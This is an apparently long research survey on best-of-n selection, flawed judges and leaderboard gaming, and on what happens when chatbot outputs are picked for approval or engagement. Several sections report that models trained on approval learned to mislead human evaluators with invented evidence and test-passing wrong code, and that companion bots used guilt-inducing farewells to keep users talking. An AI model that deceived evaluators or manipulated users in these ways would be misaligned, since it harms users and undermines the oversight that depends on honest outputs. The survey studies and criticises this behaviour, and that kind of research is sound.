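Training the judge on more data helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tested proxy judges trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with 8,192 responses per prompt. The largest gain in true value that a proxy could achieve rose roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M only from about 2.5 to 3.6. For some prompts, the true-value scores also departed from a normal distribution, particularly at the extremes, where the winner of best-of-n selection comes from when n is large.

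All the gold-model results share a limitation. The proxy learns to predict the scores of a similar model, which may be easier than predicting people's, and the gold model may overrate some outputs that people would reject after reading them carefully.

### Language models as judges

Developers often have an ordinary language model rate the drafts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. Each prompt came with four answers, three from a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama and one from a larger version. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and existing quality scores from the dataset served as the measure of true quality.

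GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the quality scores across all the answers, which many developers would consider good enough, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get better answers than others from every model. A judge that detects this difference between prompts will look accurate overall, but detecting it does not help to choose between four answers to one prompt. GPT-5 picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for a random pick, and its choices captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect judge would have achieved.

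That result is close to what the normal model predicts. The share of the possible improvement that a judge captures should equal the correlation between rating and true value within a prompt, which is 27% here. Ties probably explain some of the shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of comparisons. When several answers tie for first place, the choice among them is random.

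Landesberg then asked GPT-5 to compare two answers directly instead of scoring them one at a time. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. When GPT-5 had scored two answers as equal although one was better, it nearly always picked one in a direct comparison, and its pick was right 78.5% of the time. The improvement is likely to be smaller in ordinary use, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer that was easy to spot, and comparison did not always help in stricter tests with four answers.

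GPT-5 was a weak judge in this test, but choosing answers by its scores still beat choosing at random. The test used only four answers per prompt, so it could not show whether choosing from many more would have reversed the gain.

### Choosing how many drafts to compare

Choi and colleagues tried to predict the gain before any selection takes place, using items that several people had rated. One person's rating serves as the judge's rating, and the average of the others' ratings stands in for true value. For light selection, they prove that the gain is approximately A√K + BK, the same form as in the gold-model experiments. A measures how well the judge's ratings track true value, and B measures how the gain starts to depart from A√K as selection concentrates on highly rated items. In the normal model B is zero, and A is 1 in the example with independent errors and −0.5 in the example with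 reversal.

Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the items and predicted the gains on the remaining 70%, using human ratings of summaries, translations and stories. A further test used GPT-4o as the judge. The predictions were more accurate than those based on A alone or only on how consistently the raters agreed. But the tests went only up to 0.10 nats, and choosing the better of two drafts already applies 0.19 nats, so the method has not yet been shown to work for ordinary best-of-n. It also cannot detect errors that all the raters share, because it counts them as true value.

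Earlier theoretical work assumed that a reward model's scores were numerically close to true value on average, and found best-of-n inferior to more complicated methods. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) instead measure a reward model's accuracy by how often it ranks two random outputs correctly, and success by how often the chosen output is better than a random one. By this standard, best-of-n with the right n is as good as any method that works by sampling and scoring outputs.

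The best n can be fairly small even when the judge ranks pairs very accurately. In the earlier example, where 1% of drafts were impressive fabrications, the judge ranked about 98% of random pairs correctly because few pairs included a fabrication. Yet the judge's top pick from 70 drafts was slightly worse than a random draft. Pairwise accuracy on typical outputs is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge rates the few outputs that win when n is large.

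Sriraman and Block propose a version of best-of-n that penalizes outputs for becoming much more likely than they were in the base distribution, and they prove that its performance does not decline as n grows. If the penalty were instead a hard limit of M times each output's base probability, the result would be a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

### The chatbot leaderboard

Companies can also apply best-of-n to whole models by testing many versions in private on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, and publishing only the one with the highest score. Arena users enter a prompt, get answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores and a public ranking, which companies advertise.

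Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million Chatbot Arena contests and found that some providers privately tested several versions of a model and released only the best-rated. They traced 27 private models to Meta in the period before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and ten to Google between January and March. Providers did not have to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

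To measure the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. This is true, but a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise. If the margins, about ±21 points, are standard 95% intervals, the higher of two identical copies scores about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead means winning about 53% of the votes. Arena itself estimated a gain of around 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes.

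Singh and colleagues also reported a simulated gain, but it is weak evidence about the real leaderboard. They put it at roughly 100 points for ten versions in one place and roughly 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the result depends on how much the simulated versions vary, and that the researchers set that variation arbitrarily.

Some of the other disagreements are about fairness. Singh and colleagues say only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions, while Arena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to everyone. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product.

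Arena mainly argued that any error from private testing soon disappears because new users keep voting on the published model. This is true of errors due to the luck of who voted on which prompts, but new votes don't correct for tastes that all voters share. If voters prefer friendly, enthusiastic answers to accurate ones, a model chosen for its friendliness will keep its high score however many more people vote. Arena's operators did not see this as a problem. The Decoder quotes them as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing."

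When Meta released Llama 4, an experimental version of its Maverick model ranked second on a leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and the version that the public could download was different. The leaderboard's operators said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*.

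TechEDT's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the public version ranked below several older models when Arena tested it, and cited a user who had found it in 32nd place. In an interview quoted by The Decoder, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. The gap between the two versions became visible only when people voted on the one Meta had released, and more votes on the experimental version would not have revealed it.

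### Rescoring the winner

The simplest remedy is to have a second judge rate the winner without knowing the first rating. In the normal model with independent errors, the best of 16 has an average first rating of 2.50. If the second judge's errors are unrelated to the first judge's, the second rating averages 1.25, the winner's average true value. In the example with reversal, it averages −0.62. A company could rescore several winners along with some randomly chosen drafts to find out whether its selection works better than choosing at random.

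A second rating corrects less of the overstatement if the two judges make the same mistakes. If their errors have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, the second rating averages 1.88 in the first example, so half the overstatement remains. A second copy of the same reward model would give the same score and remove none of it. A person who checks facts, or a program that runs the code, is a better second judge of a language model's choices than another language model with similar training.

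The second rating must also come after the choice is final. If the second judge rejects the winner and the company sends the runner-up, then the third-placed draft, and so on until one passes, the company is redrawing until a draft is accepted. The accepted draft's second rating is then too high as well, and only a third judge could give an unbiased one.

Arena has adopted a form of rescoring. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets providers test several versions privately, but marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its public release. If a model appears on the leaderboard before release, the provider must also confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. A version of the policy dated April 2026 already contained both rules. The rules address lucky votes and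 the substitution of one model for another, but they don't correct for tastes that voters share.

### Reporting how many candidates there were

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to go further by publishing every score, including those of withdrawn versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Under the current policy, providers can still withdraw an unreleased model, and Arena shares the model's results with them privately.

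Someone who knows how much true values and errors vary can estimate a draft's true value from its rating without knowing n. In the example with independent errors, a draft rated 2.50 has an expected true value of 1.25 whether it was the best of 16 or the only one. People outside a company rarely know how much true values and errors vary, so n is important evidence for them. A single draft has about a 4% chance of being rated 2.50 or higher, while the best of 16 is rated 2.50 on average.

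In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden versions a company could have tested before its lead over a competitor stopped being statistically convincing. The number depends on how similar the versions are. On a fixed set of test questions, near-copies get nearly the same questions right, so choosing among them gains little. In their examples, choosing among 27 related versions gains as much from luck as choosing among 5 to 19 unrelated ones.

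They applied the method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by automatic tests instead of votes. Of 394 leads that one provider's model had over the next provider's, 391 were too small to be statistically convincing even without hidden selection. The top-ranked model's lead was one of the other three. Under their two main assumptions about how alike the versions were, that lead would remain convincing if the model had been selected from 13 to 17 versions, but not from 27, the number Singh and colleagues had traced to Meta on Chatbot Arena. On a newer edition of the leaderboard, one lead remained convincing after every correction they tried.

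Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask each provider for the number of candidates, or test the winner on new data. They add that the number alone is not enough, because a provider can look at the first results and design the next candidates to score higher. Leaderboards should therefore also ask for a record showing that the provider settled on all its candidates before seeing any scores.

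## Experiments on whether selected answers mislead people

A second judge can correct an inflated rating only by noticing what the first judge missed. The person who picks an answer and the person who reads it may both be in a hurry, trust fluent writing and check few facts. Experiments have measured how often people accept wrong answers, and whether they do so more often when the answers are optimized for approval.

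### Why the remaining errors can be harder to spot

Redrawing can remove most wrong answers and still leave the ones that are hardest to recognize. Suppose a model is wrong 20% of the time. Half of its wrong answers are clumsy, and readers accept these with probability 0.2; the other half are polished and are accepted with probability 0.6. Readers accept half of the right answers with probability 0.7 and the other half with probability 0.9. A reader who judges a single draft then accepts 40% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones.

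Suppose a user regenerates an answer until satisfied and sends the result to a colleague with the same tastes. Only 11% of the answers the colleague receives are wrong, but three quarters of the wrong ones are polished. The colleague accepts 50% of the wrong answers and 81% of the right ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates, which measures how well a reader can tell right answers from wrong ones, shrinks from 40 points to 31. The colleague is still better off overall, because fewer of the answers are wrong.

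This happens whenever wrong answers differ in how convincing they are and the same things convince both readers. The size of the effect depends on how people judge answers.

### Training a model to win approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether optimizing for approval makes people worse at judging answers. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries. Nobody in the experiment chose among drafts, so the results apply directly only to developers who train on approval.

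The experiment had two tasks. In the reading task, a model received a question about a text, chose one of two answers and argued for it. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens. Thirty-five evaluators, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could write their own tests and run the code. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

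The experiments used slower, more thorough checks to judge whether answers were correct. Several people with no time limit had determined the right answers to the reading questions, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, with an average of 34 tests per problem.

Wen and colleagues trained small, older models with about 7 billion parameters each. For the reading task, they used two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of similar arguments and one that learned from votes on Chatbot Arena. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study wrote only 2.4 simple tests per program on average.

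| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

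Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it got wrong.

Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, although the evaluators did not become careless. They used the full three minutes on the reading task with both the original and the trained model. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

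An error rate of 58.5% is worse than tossing a coin. If half of the answers were right, evaluators accepted about 48% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones. Before the model was trained, they would have accepted about 55% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones. If a user with these acceptance rates kept redrawing until they accepted an answer, and the rates held for repeated answers to one question, redrawing would cut the share of wrong answers from 50% to 43% with the original model but raise it to 58% with the trained one.

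On the reading task, the original model often invented evidence, but some of it was nonsensical or irrelevant, and some of the model's arguments switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, the model misled people with more convincing invented evidence, quotations better chosen to support the wrong answer, and arguments that stuck to one side. The logical gaps in its arguments were also harder to see.

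On the programming task, wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the evaluator accepted the trained model's program, which passed only 26.8% of the problem's full set of tests, and rejected the original model's, which passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely on their tests instead of reading the code. The trained model made fewer of the mistakes that evaluators look for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

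As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for true correctness instead. Correctness improved, and the acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less than under the other rewards. Flaws in those rewards therefore seem to have caused most of the damage.

Wen and colleagues tried to detect flawed programs automatically with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations. Probes of this kind had detected such programs almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write them, but the probe did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval.

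### The dispute over the reading task

The reading result is weaker evidence than it appears. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the experiment for *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the software had cut each text to about 480 tokens during training, roughly a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o classified 89% of the shortened texts as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not receive the text at all, so they could not distinguish true arguments from invented ones. In the reruns, the trained models learned to give the same answer letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

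Chandna and colleagues then gave both the model and the reward model the full text, switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they cut the text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The slight fall in the original setup therefore seems to have depended on the older model or its prompts.

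Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate, because people short of time cannot check every answer against a long article either. They also said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs short, and that they had never rewarded deception. Their critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

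The study found that people in a hurry accepted more wrong answers when the arguments were more polished. The critics did not repeat this human part of the study, and the finding still stands for the outputs it tested. It remains unclear how often training produces such arguments when the model could have been rewarded for correct answers. The criticism applies less to the programming result, because the software cut only about a third of the problem descriptions, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. But that result comes from ten evaluators and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

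The dispute also suggests that regenerating answers is risky when the chatbot lacks the information it needs. If it has seen only the first pages of a contract, every answer about the rest is a guess. The answers then differ mainly in how convincing they are, so a user who keeps regenerating them is mostly selecting for persuasiveness.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) used selection among drafts. In its three experiments, British adults discussed a political issue with a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a particular position, and rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In total, 42,357 people took part, some more than once, which brought the participant count to 76,977.

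Some of the chatbots in the second and third experiments used best-of-n on every turn. They generated 12 candidate replies in one experiment and 20 in the other, and the participant saw only the reply that a reward model scored highest. The reward model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the person's opinion.

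With two versions of the open model Llama 3.1, choosing replies this way increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. It also lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. Training the same models to imitate especially persuasive conversations did not detectably increase persuasion, but it raised accuracy by 4.89 points.

Commercial models such as GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 gained much less from the selection, 0.63 points on a baseline of 9.8. They had no measurable gain in the experiment with 12 candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models produce more consistent replies, which would give the reward model less variation to choose from.

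Choosing the best of 12 replies applies at most 1.57 nats of selection pressure. Conversations lasted seven turns on average, so the pressure on a whole conversation could reach about 11 nats, far more than a user applies by picking one answer out of four. Accuracy fell by about two points, which is small for that much pressure. But the replies were selected only for persuasiveness, and a user who picks the most helpful-looking answer may do more or less damage.

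The loss of accuracy seems to have been a side effect. The chosen Llama replies contained about 1.15 more factual claims per conversation, and across the experiments, conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive and less accurate. False claims did not persuade people better than true ones. When the researchers told a model to make up evidence, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.51 percentage points, but it did not become more persuasive. A reward model can therefore select for errors even if the errors don't persuade anyone, as long as they tend to occur alongside something that does.

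The paper's most striking numbers do not measure the effect of choosing replies. The 15.9-point shift, with 30% of claims inaccurate, is an estimate for a setup that combines the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalization. The newer of two GPT-4o versions was 3.50 points more persuasive and 12.53 points less accurate, but that difference comes from OpenAI's training.

A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of the claims, and on a sample of them its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. The experiment shows that selection made the replies less accurate. It does not show whether people became worse at judging them, because participants were not tested on telling true claims from false ones.

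### What people do with several answers

The participants in those conversations never saw the losing replies. Seeing them might have helped, because contradictory answers cannot both be right. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Each participant gave an answer, read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant and then answered again. Every passage named either the United Kingdom, the correct answer, or Germany. Participants could not look anything up.

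Almost everyone followed the AI when it did not contradict itself. After reading only correct passages, 95% of participants whose first answer was wrong switched to the right one. The same share of those who were right at first switched to the wrong answer after reading only incorrect passages.

When one of three passages disagreed with the other two, 71% of the first group switched to a correct majority and 69% of the second group switched to an incorrect one. Disagreement made people harder to sway, but about equally so in both directions. It gave them a reason for doubt without telling them which passage to doubt. (The last figure comes from only 16 people.)

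Lee and colleagues also asked people about details in the passages and combined the answers into a comprehension score. Average scores were similar whether or not the passages agreed. After adjusting for how many passages were correct, they found that disagreement helped people who read two passages but had no significant effect on those who read three. In simulations of AI models that were right between 50% and 98% of the time, two passages gave better comprehension than one, and three gave worse.

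The participants' explanations suggest why a third passage did not help. Some people who noticed a contradiction said they had reconsidered the text. With three passages, others went with the majority, and one was confident because Germany had come up twice. Some picked the passage that seemed more logical or fluent, though neither quality shows which country has more laureates. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that people also sometimes prefer a well-written answer that flatters them to a correct one.

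Agreement between answers can also make people too confident. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a study in which people thought aloud while using ChatGPT on the same tasks in two rounds. Their confidence rose in 19 instances and fell in 8, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. One reason they gave for feeling more confident was that ChatGPT had repeated its answer.

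*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (2025) reports that participants relied less on a chatbot when its answers were inconsistent, but found no strong evidence that the answers' correctness affected reliance. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability* (2025), one participant trusted the model's reasoning more after seeing several responses in the same format, although a model can easily repeat a format while getting the facts wrong.

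*What Does AI Do for Cultural Interpretation?* (2026) reports a more favourable result from an experiment on reading poems. One group could see an AI interpretation and click to open two more. Those who opened more than one wrote better interpretations of their own, although they enjoyed the task less. But participants chose whether to click, and the more diligent ones may have clicked more often. A poem also has no single correct reading, so the result provides little evidence about catching factual errors.

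### When comparing answers should help

Comparing drafts catches a model's occasional errors but misses its habitual ones. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 80% of the time, a second draft has an 80% chance of contradicting a wrong first draft. If the model is right only 10% of the time, that chance is 10%. Choosing the majority answer from three drafts would raise accuracy on such a question from 80% to 90%, but would lower it from 40% to 35% when the model is wrong more often than right.

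A contradiction between two drafts is useful only if the person has the time and means to resolve it. A text of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read, and Wen's evaluators had three, so they had to judge most of the argument by how it sounded. People choosing between two long answers in a chat window often have to do the same. They should do better with enough time to read the source, because they can look for the passage the two drafts disagree about.

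None of these experiments compared specialists with laypeople, so the effect of expertise is harder to assess. The evaluators on the programming task knew Python well but still made more mistakes when judging the trained model's programs. Looking for common errors helped them less once those errors had become rare. Participants in the Nobel experiment who already had the right answer usually abandoned it when all the passages contradicted it, though some may only have guessed. Expertise should protect people mainly when they are sure of the answer or know how to check it.

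The check on a selected answer should differ from the one used to select it, as with rescoring a winner. Another simple test reveals little about programs selected with simple tests, but the full set of tests still exposes most of the wrong ones. A reader who has chosen the clearest of four explanations would have to check it by looking up one of its facts or redoing one of its calculations.

### The missing experiment

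No published experiment appears to have let people regenerate a chatbot's answers, or pick one of several, and measured how often the answer they kept was right. In the closest studies, researchers trained the model, let a reward model choose, or gave people a fixed set of passages to read.

Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could write questions with known answers and have a model produce 50 drafts for each, keeping the questions that it gets right between 20% and 80% of the time. The accuracy of a random draft would then be known exactly. Participants would be assigned at random to one of four groups:

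- People in the first group would get a single draft.
- The second group would have a retry button that replaces the old draft with a new one.
- The third group would have the same button, but the old drafts would stay on the screen.
- The fourth group would choose from four drafts side by side.

Comparing the kept answers with random drafts would show whether selection helped. Comparing the two retry groups would show how much people gain from being able to see the drafts they rejected. Each group would include specialists and laypeople, some with a three-minute limit and others with no limit, and some with web search and others without. Detecting a difference of five percentage points between two groups would require about 1,600 kept answers per group, and more if one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together.

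In a second stage, new readers would judge a mixture of kept answers and random drafts without knowing which were which. If they accepted wrong answers more often when a person had selected them, selection alone would have made errors harder to spot. Existing evidence suggests that people with plenty of time and a way to check the answers would keep better ones than a random draft. The result is much harder to predict for people who are in a hurry, cannot check anything and no longer see the drafts they rejected.

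## Chai: the retry button as a training label

Chatbot companies can log every press of the retry button to see which answers people keep, but they can't tell from the log whether those answers were better. Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI characters, trained on these logs anyway. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company turned retries into labels, trained a reward model on them and used the model to select the responses users saw. Chai has since changed its methods, but the 2023 system is still the clearest documented case of regeneration used as a training signal.

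### What a retry records

The app's characters are friends, mentors or fictional figures that users create from short descriptions. In a post on its training methods, Chai said the app sent over 70 million replies a day. Users retried about 20% of these, edited 3% and rated 1%, which gave the company 14 million retries a day but only 700,000 star ratings. The ratings also carried little information, since 84.3% were the top score of four stars.

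Under the retry label, a reply counts as bad if the user regenerated it at least once, and as good otherwise. A reply therefore counts as good without any action from the user, and about four fifths of replies are labeled good.

Not pressing retry can mean several things. If a reply is so bad that the user closes the app, it still counts as good because they never pressed retry. The fifth version of a reply also counts as good if the user settles for it because they are tired of trying. A user who likes a reply but presses retry to see what else the character might say labels it bad.

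The retry label also misses errors that users don't notice. Suppose users retry 25% of dull but accurate replies and 15% of lively ones that contain an invented fact. A reward model trained on these retries will learn to score the lively replies higher, and more data will reinforce this.

Irvine and colleagues also tried a label based on whether the conversation continued. This label registers when a user gives up, but it also penalizes the last reply before a user leaves for an unrelated reason, such as going to bed. A third label combined the two, counting a reply as good only if the user did not retry it and sent at least two more messages. None of the three labels can detect an error that the user doesn't notice.

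### Four drafts for every reply

The chatbot was GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. Chai had trained it further on novels and other literature because ordinary conversation data made it bland. The reward model was a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters. It took the recent part of the conversation and a candidate reply as input, and estimated the probability that the reply would get a good label.

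The chatbot generated four drafts of each reply, and the user saw only the one that the reward model scored highest (best-of-4). The chatbot did not change. Generating more drafts made conversations longer, but it also cost more and risked delays, which shortened conversations, so Irvine and colleagues used four in most of their tests.

More training data made the reward model more effective. It lengthened conversations by 8.58% in a short test when trained on 1.5 million retry labels, and by 20.59% when trained on 12 million. Making the model about twelve times larger helped less, raising the gain from 27.95% to 32.82% with the combined label.

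### The user's own retries

Users could still press retry on the reply the reward model had chosen, which added a second round of selection. The effects of the two rounds multiply, as they do when an operator redraws from a quantilizer. If a user accepts 80% of the replies they see, best-of-4 and the retry button can together make a draft up to five times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If the user accepts only 25%, the limit is 16 times.

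The reward model selected more strongly than most users did. Best-of-4 applies up to 0.64 nats of selection pressure to each reply, while a user who accepts 80% of replies applies about 0.22. Conversations averaged about 11 replies, so the reward model's pressure could reach 7 nats over a whole conversation.

The reward model also limited what a user could find by retrying. Suppose that 30% of the chatbot's drafts are blunt and that the reward model always ranks them below the others. A blunt reply then reaches the user only if all four drafts are blunt, which happens 0.8% of the time. A user who wants one would need about 123 replies on average to get it, instead of three or four without the reward model. If the company trains its next reward model on the resulting retries, the data will contain few blunt replies, even if many users would have liked them.

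### The 30-day test

Irvine and colleagues tested the same chatbot with each of three reward models, one for each label, and without a reward model. They assigned separate groups of new users to the four systems and followed them for 30 days. Retention is the share of new users still using the app on day 30. All figures in the table are changes relative to the system without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retries | Retention at 30 days |
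|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

If 100 of 1,000 new users would otherwise have stayed, about 125 would have stayed with the retry label and about 130 with the combined label. The margins of error for these two labels overlap, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The retry label's advantage over the continuation label is larger than the margins. Chai ran the test on its own platform. The published text still has placeholders in place of some results, so the paper's completed tables are the safest part to rely on.

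In a short test with 12 million labels each, the continuation label lengthened conversations by 50.87% and the retry label by 20.59%. However, the continuation label produced only half the retry label's gain in retention. Chai used conversation length as a quick substitute for retention, which takes a month to measure. It usually ran a 30-day test only on a reward model that set a new record for conversation length. The retry label would therefore have lost to the continuation label at the first stage although it improved retention more, so Goodhart's law applied to the company's choice of reward model as well as to the reward model's choice of replies.

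The retry label also reduced retries surprisingly little. Suppose each draft has an independent 20% chance of provoking a retry, and the reward model always predicts correctly which drafts will. Users would then retry only when all four drafts were bad, or 0.16% of the time. The actual reduction of 7.9% would lower a 20% retry rate only to about 18.4%. Either the small reward model predicted retries poorly, or most retries had little to do with which of the four drafts the user saw, perhaps because some users simply like to browse.

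Fewer retries are also unlikely to be the main reason people came back, because the continuation label reduced retries slightly more than the retry label did but kept fewer users. The retry label may have steered the chatbot away from replies that annoyed people but did not make them press the button, though the test did not examine the content of the chosen replies.

### Replies that keep people talking

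Researchers at Meta and New York University examined the chosen replies in a similar system. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot, had sent to its users. Each model predicted a different user reaction, such as whether the user would reply at all, write a long reply or write a joyful one. For each test conversation, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidates and a reward model picked one.

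Crowdworkers then compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's ordinary ones. GPT-3.5 checked the replies for unwanted behaviour, and its answers matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. In the table, net preference is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost.

| Reaction the reward model predicted | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
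|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary BlenderBot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting for any reply, which is nearly the same as using Chai's continuation label, raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%, and crowdworkers liked the results no better than ordinary replies. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot may have provoked people into answering. The reported percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per method. With a sample that small, chance could almost explain the rise. The difference between selecting for any reply and selecting for joy is much larger, so the choice of user signal clearly matters.

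The experiment does not show that Chai's system had the same effect. Choosing from 20 candidates applies about three times as much selection pressure as choosing from four, and Pang and colleagues did not test a retry label. Users might well retry unfriendly replies, and the retry label would then discourage the unfriendliness that the continuation label encourages.

People can also continue a conversation that they are trying to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, had 1,161 American adults chat with a companion bot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. People sent an average of 0.23 further messages when the bot gave an ordinary farewell, and 3.60 when it said it wanted to say one more thing before they left. Guilt-inducing and controlling farewells also prolonged the chat. Curiosity and anger explained some of the extra messages,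 but enjoyment did not. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative farewell, 75.4% of people repeated that they wanted to leave.

Many of these farewells would count as successes under the continuation label. They might still reduce retention, since in a further experiment the same tactics made people more inclined to stop using the app. This could help explain why Chai's continuation label increased conversation length more than retention, although nobody has checked whether its reward model gave such farewells higher scores.

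De Freitas and colleagues also tested six real apps by saying goodbye 200 times in each. Chai's characters responded manipulatively 13.5% of the time, compared with 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika and 26.5% for Character.ai. Only Flourish, a wellness app, gave no manipulative responses. Optimizing for engagement did not make Chai the worst of these apps. But the audit came about two years after the 2023 system, and it can't be used to separate the effects of training from those of the characters people had written.

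### Accuracy and welfare

The 30-day test did not measure whether replies were accurate or whether users were better off. Accuracy matters little when a character is a dragon, but not all characters are for entertainment. In Latent Space's podcast interview *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, Chai's founder William Beauchamp recalled that the first bot to attract users was a therapist built by his sister. Someone who confides in a therapist bot may enjoy a reply, continue the conversation and return a month later even if the advice was bad.

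Chai did study the safety of its models' text in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023). A classifier rated the starting model's replies 60.0% safe on average. Chai then trained the model further on replies that users had rewritten, which are another record of what users prefer. Training on all the rewritten replies lowered the safety score to 45.7%, while training only on those that passed a safety check raised it to 70.2%. User retention was 27.6% above an earlier baseline for the less safe model and 20.6% above it for the safer one.

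Adding a filter for unsafe messages to the less safe model raised its safety score to 62.2% and its retention gain to 34.5%, the best result of all. Lu and colleagues concluded that some moderation can help a company keep its users. The filter's results support this, but the study also shows that users' own corrections can make a model more popular but less safe.

*The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), a later Chai paper, used a cruder measure, the share of words in conversations that appeared on a list of unsafe terms. The share fell after major updates, but this measure can miss a character that encourages a dangerous plan in polite language.

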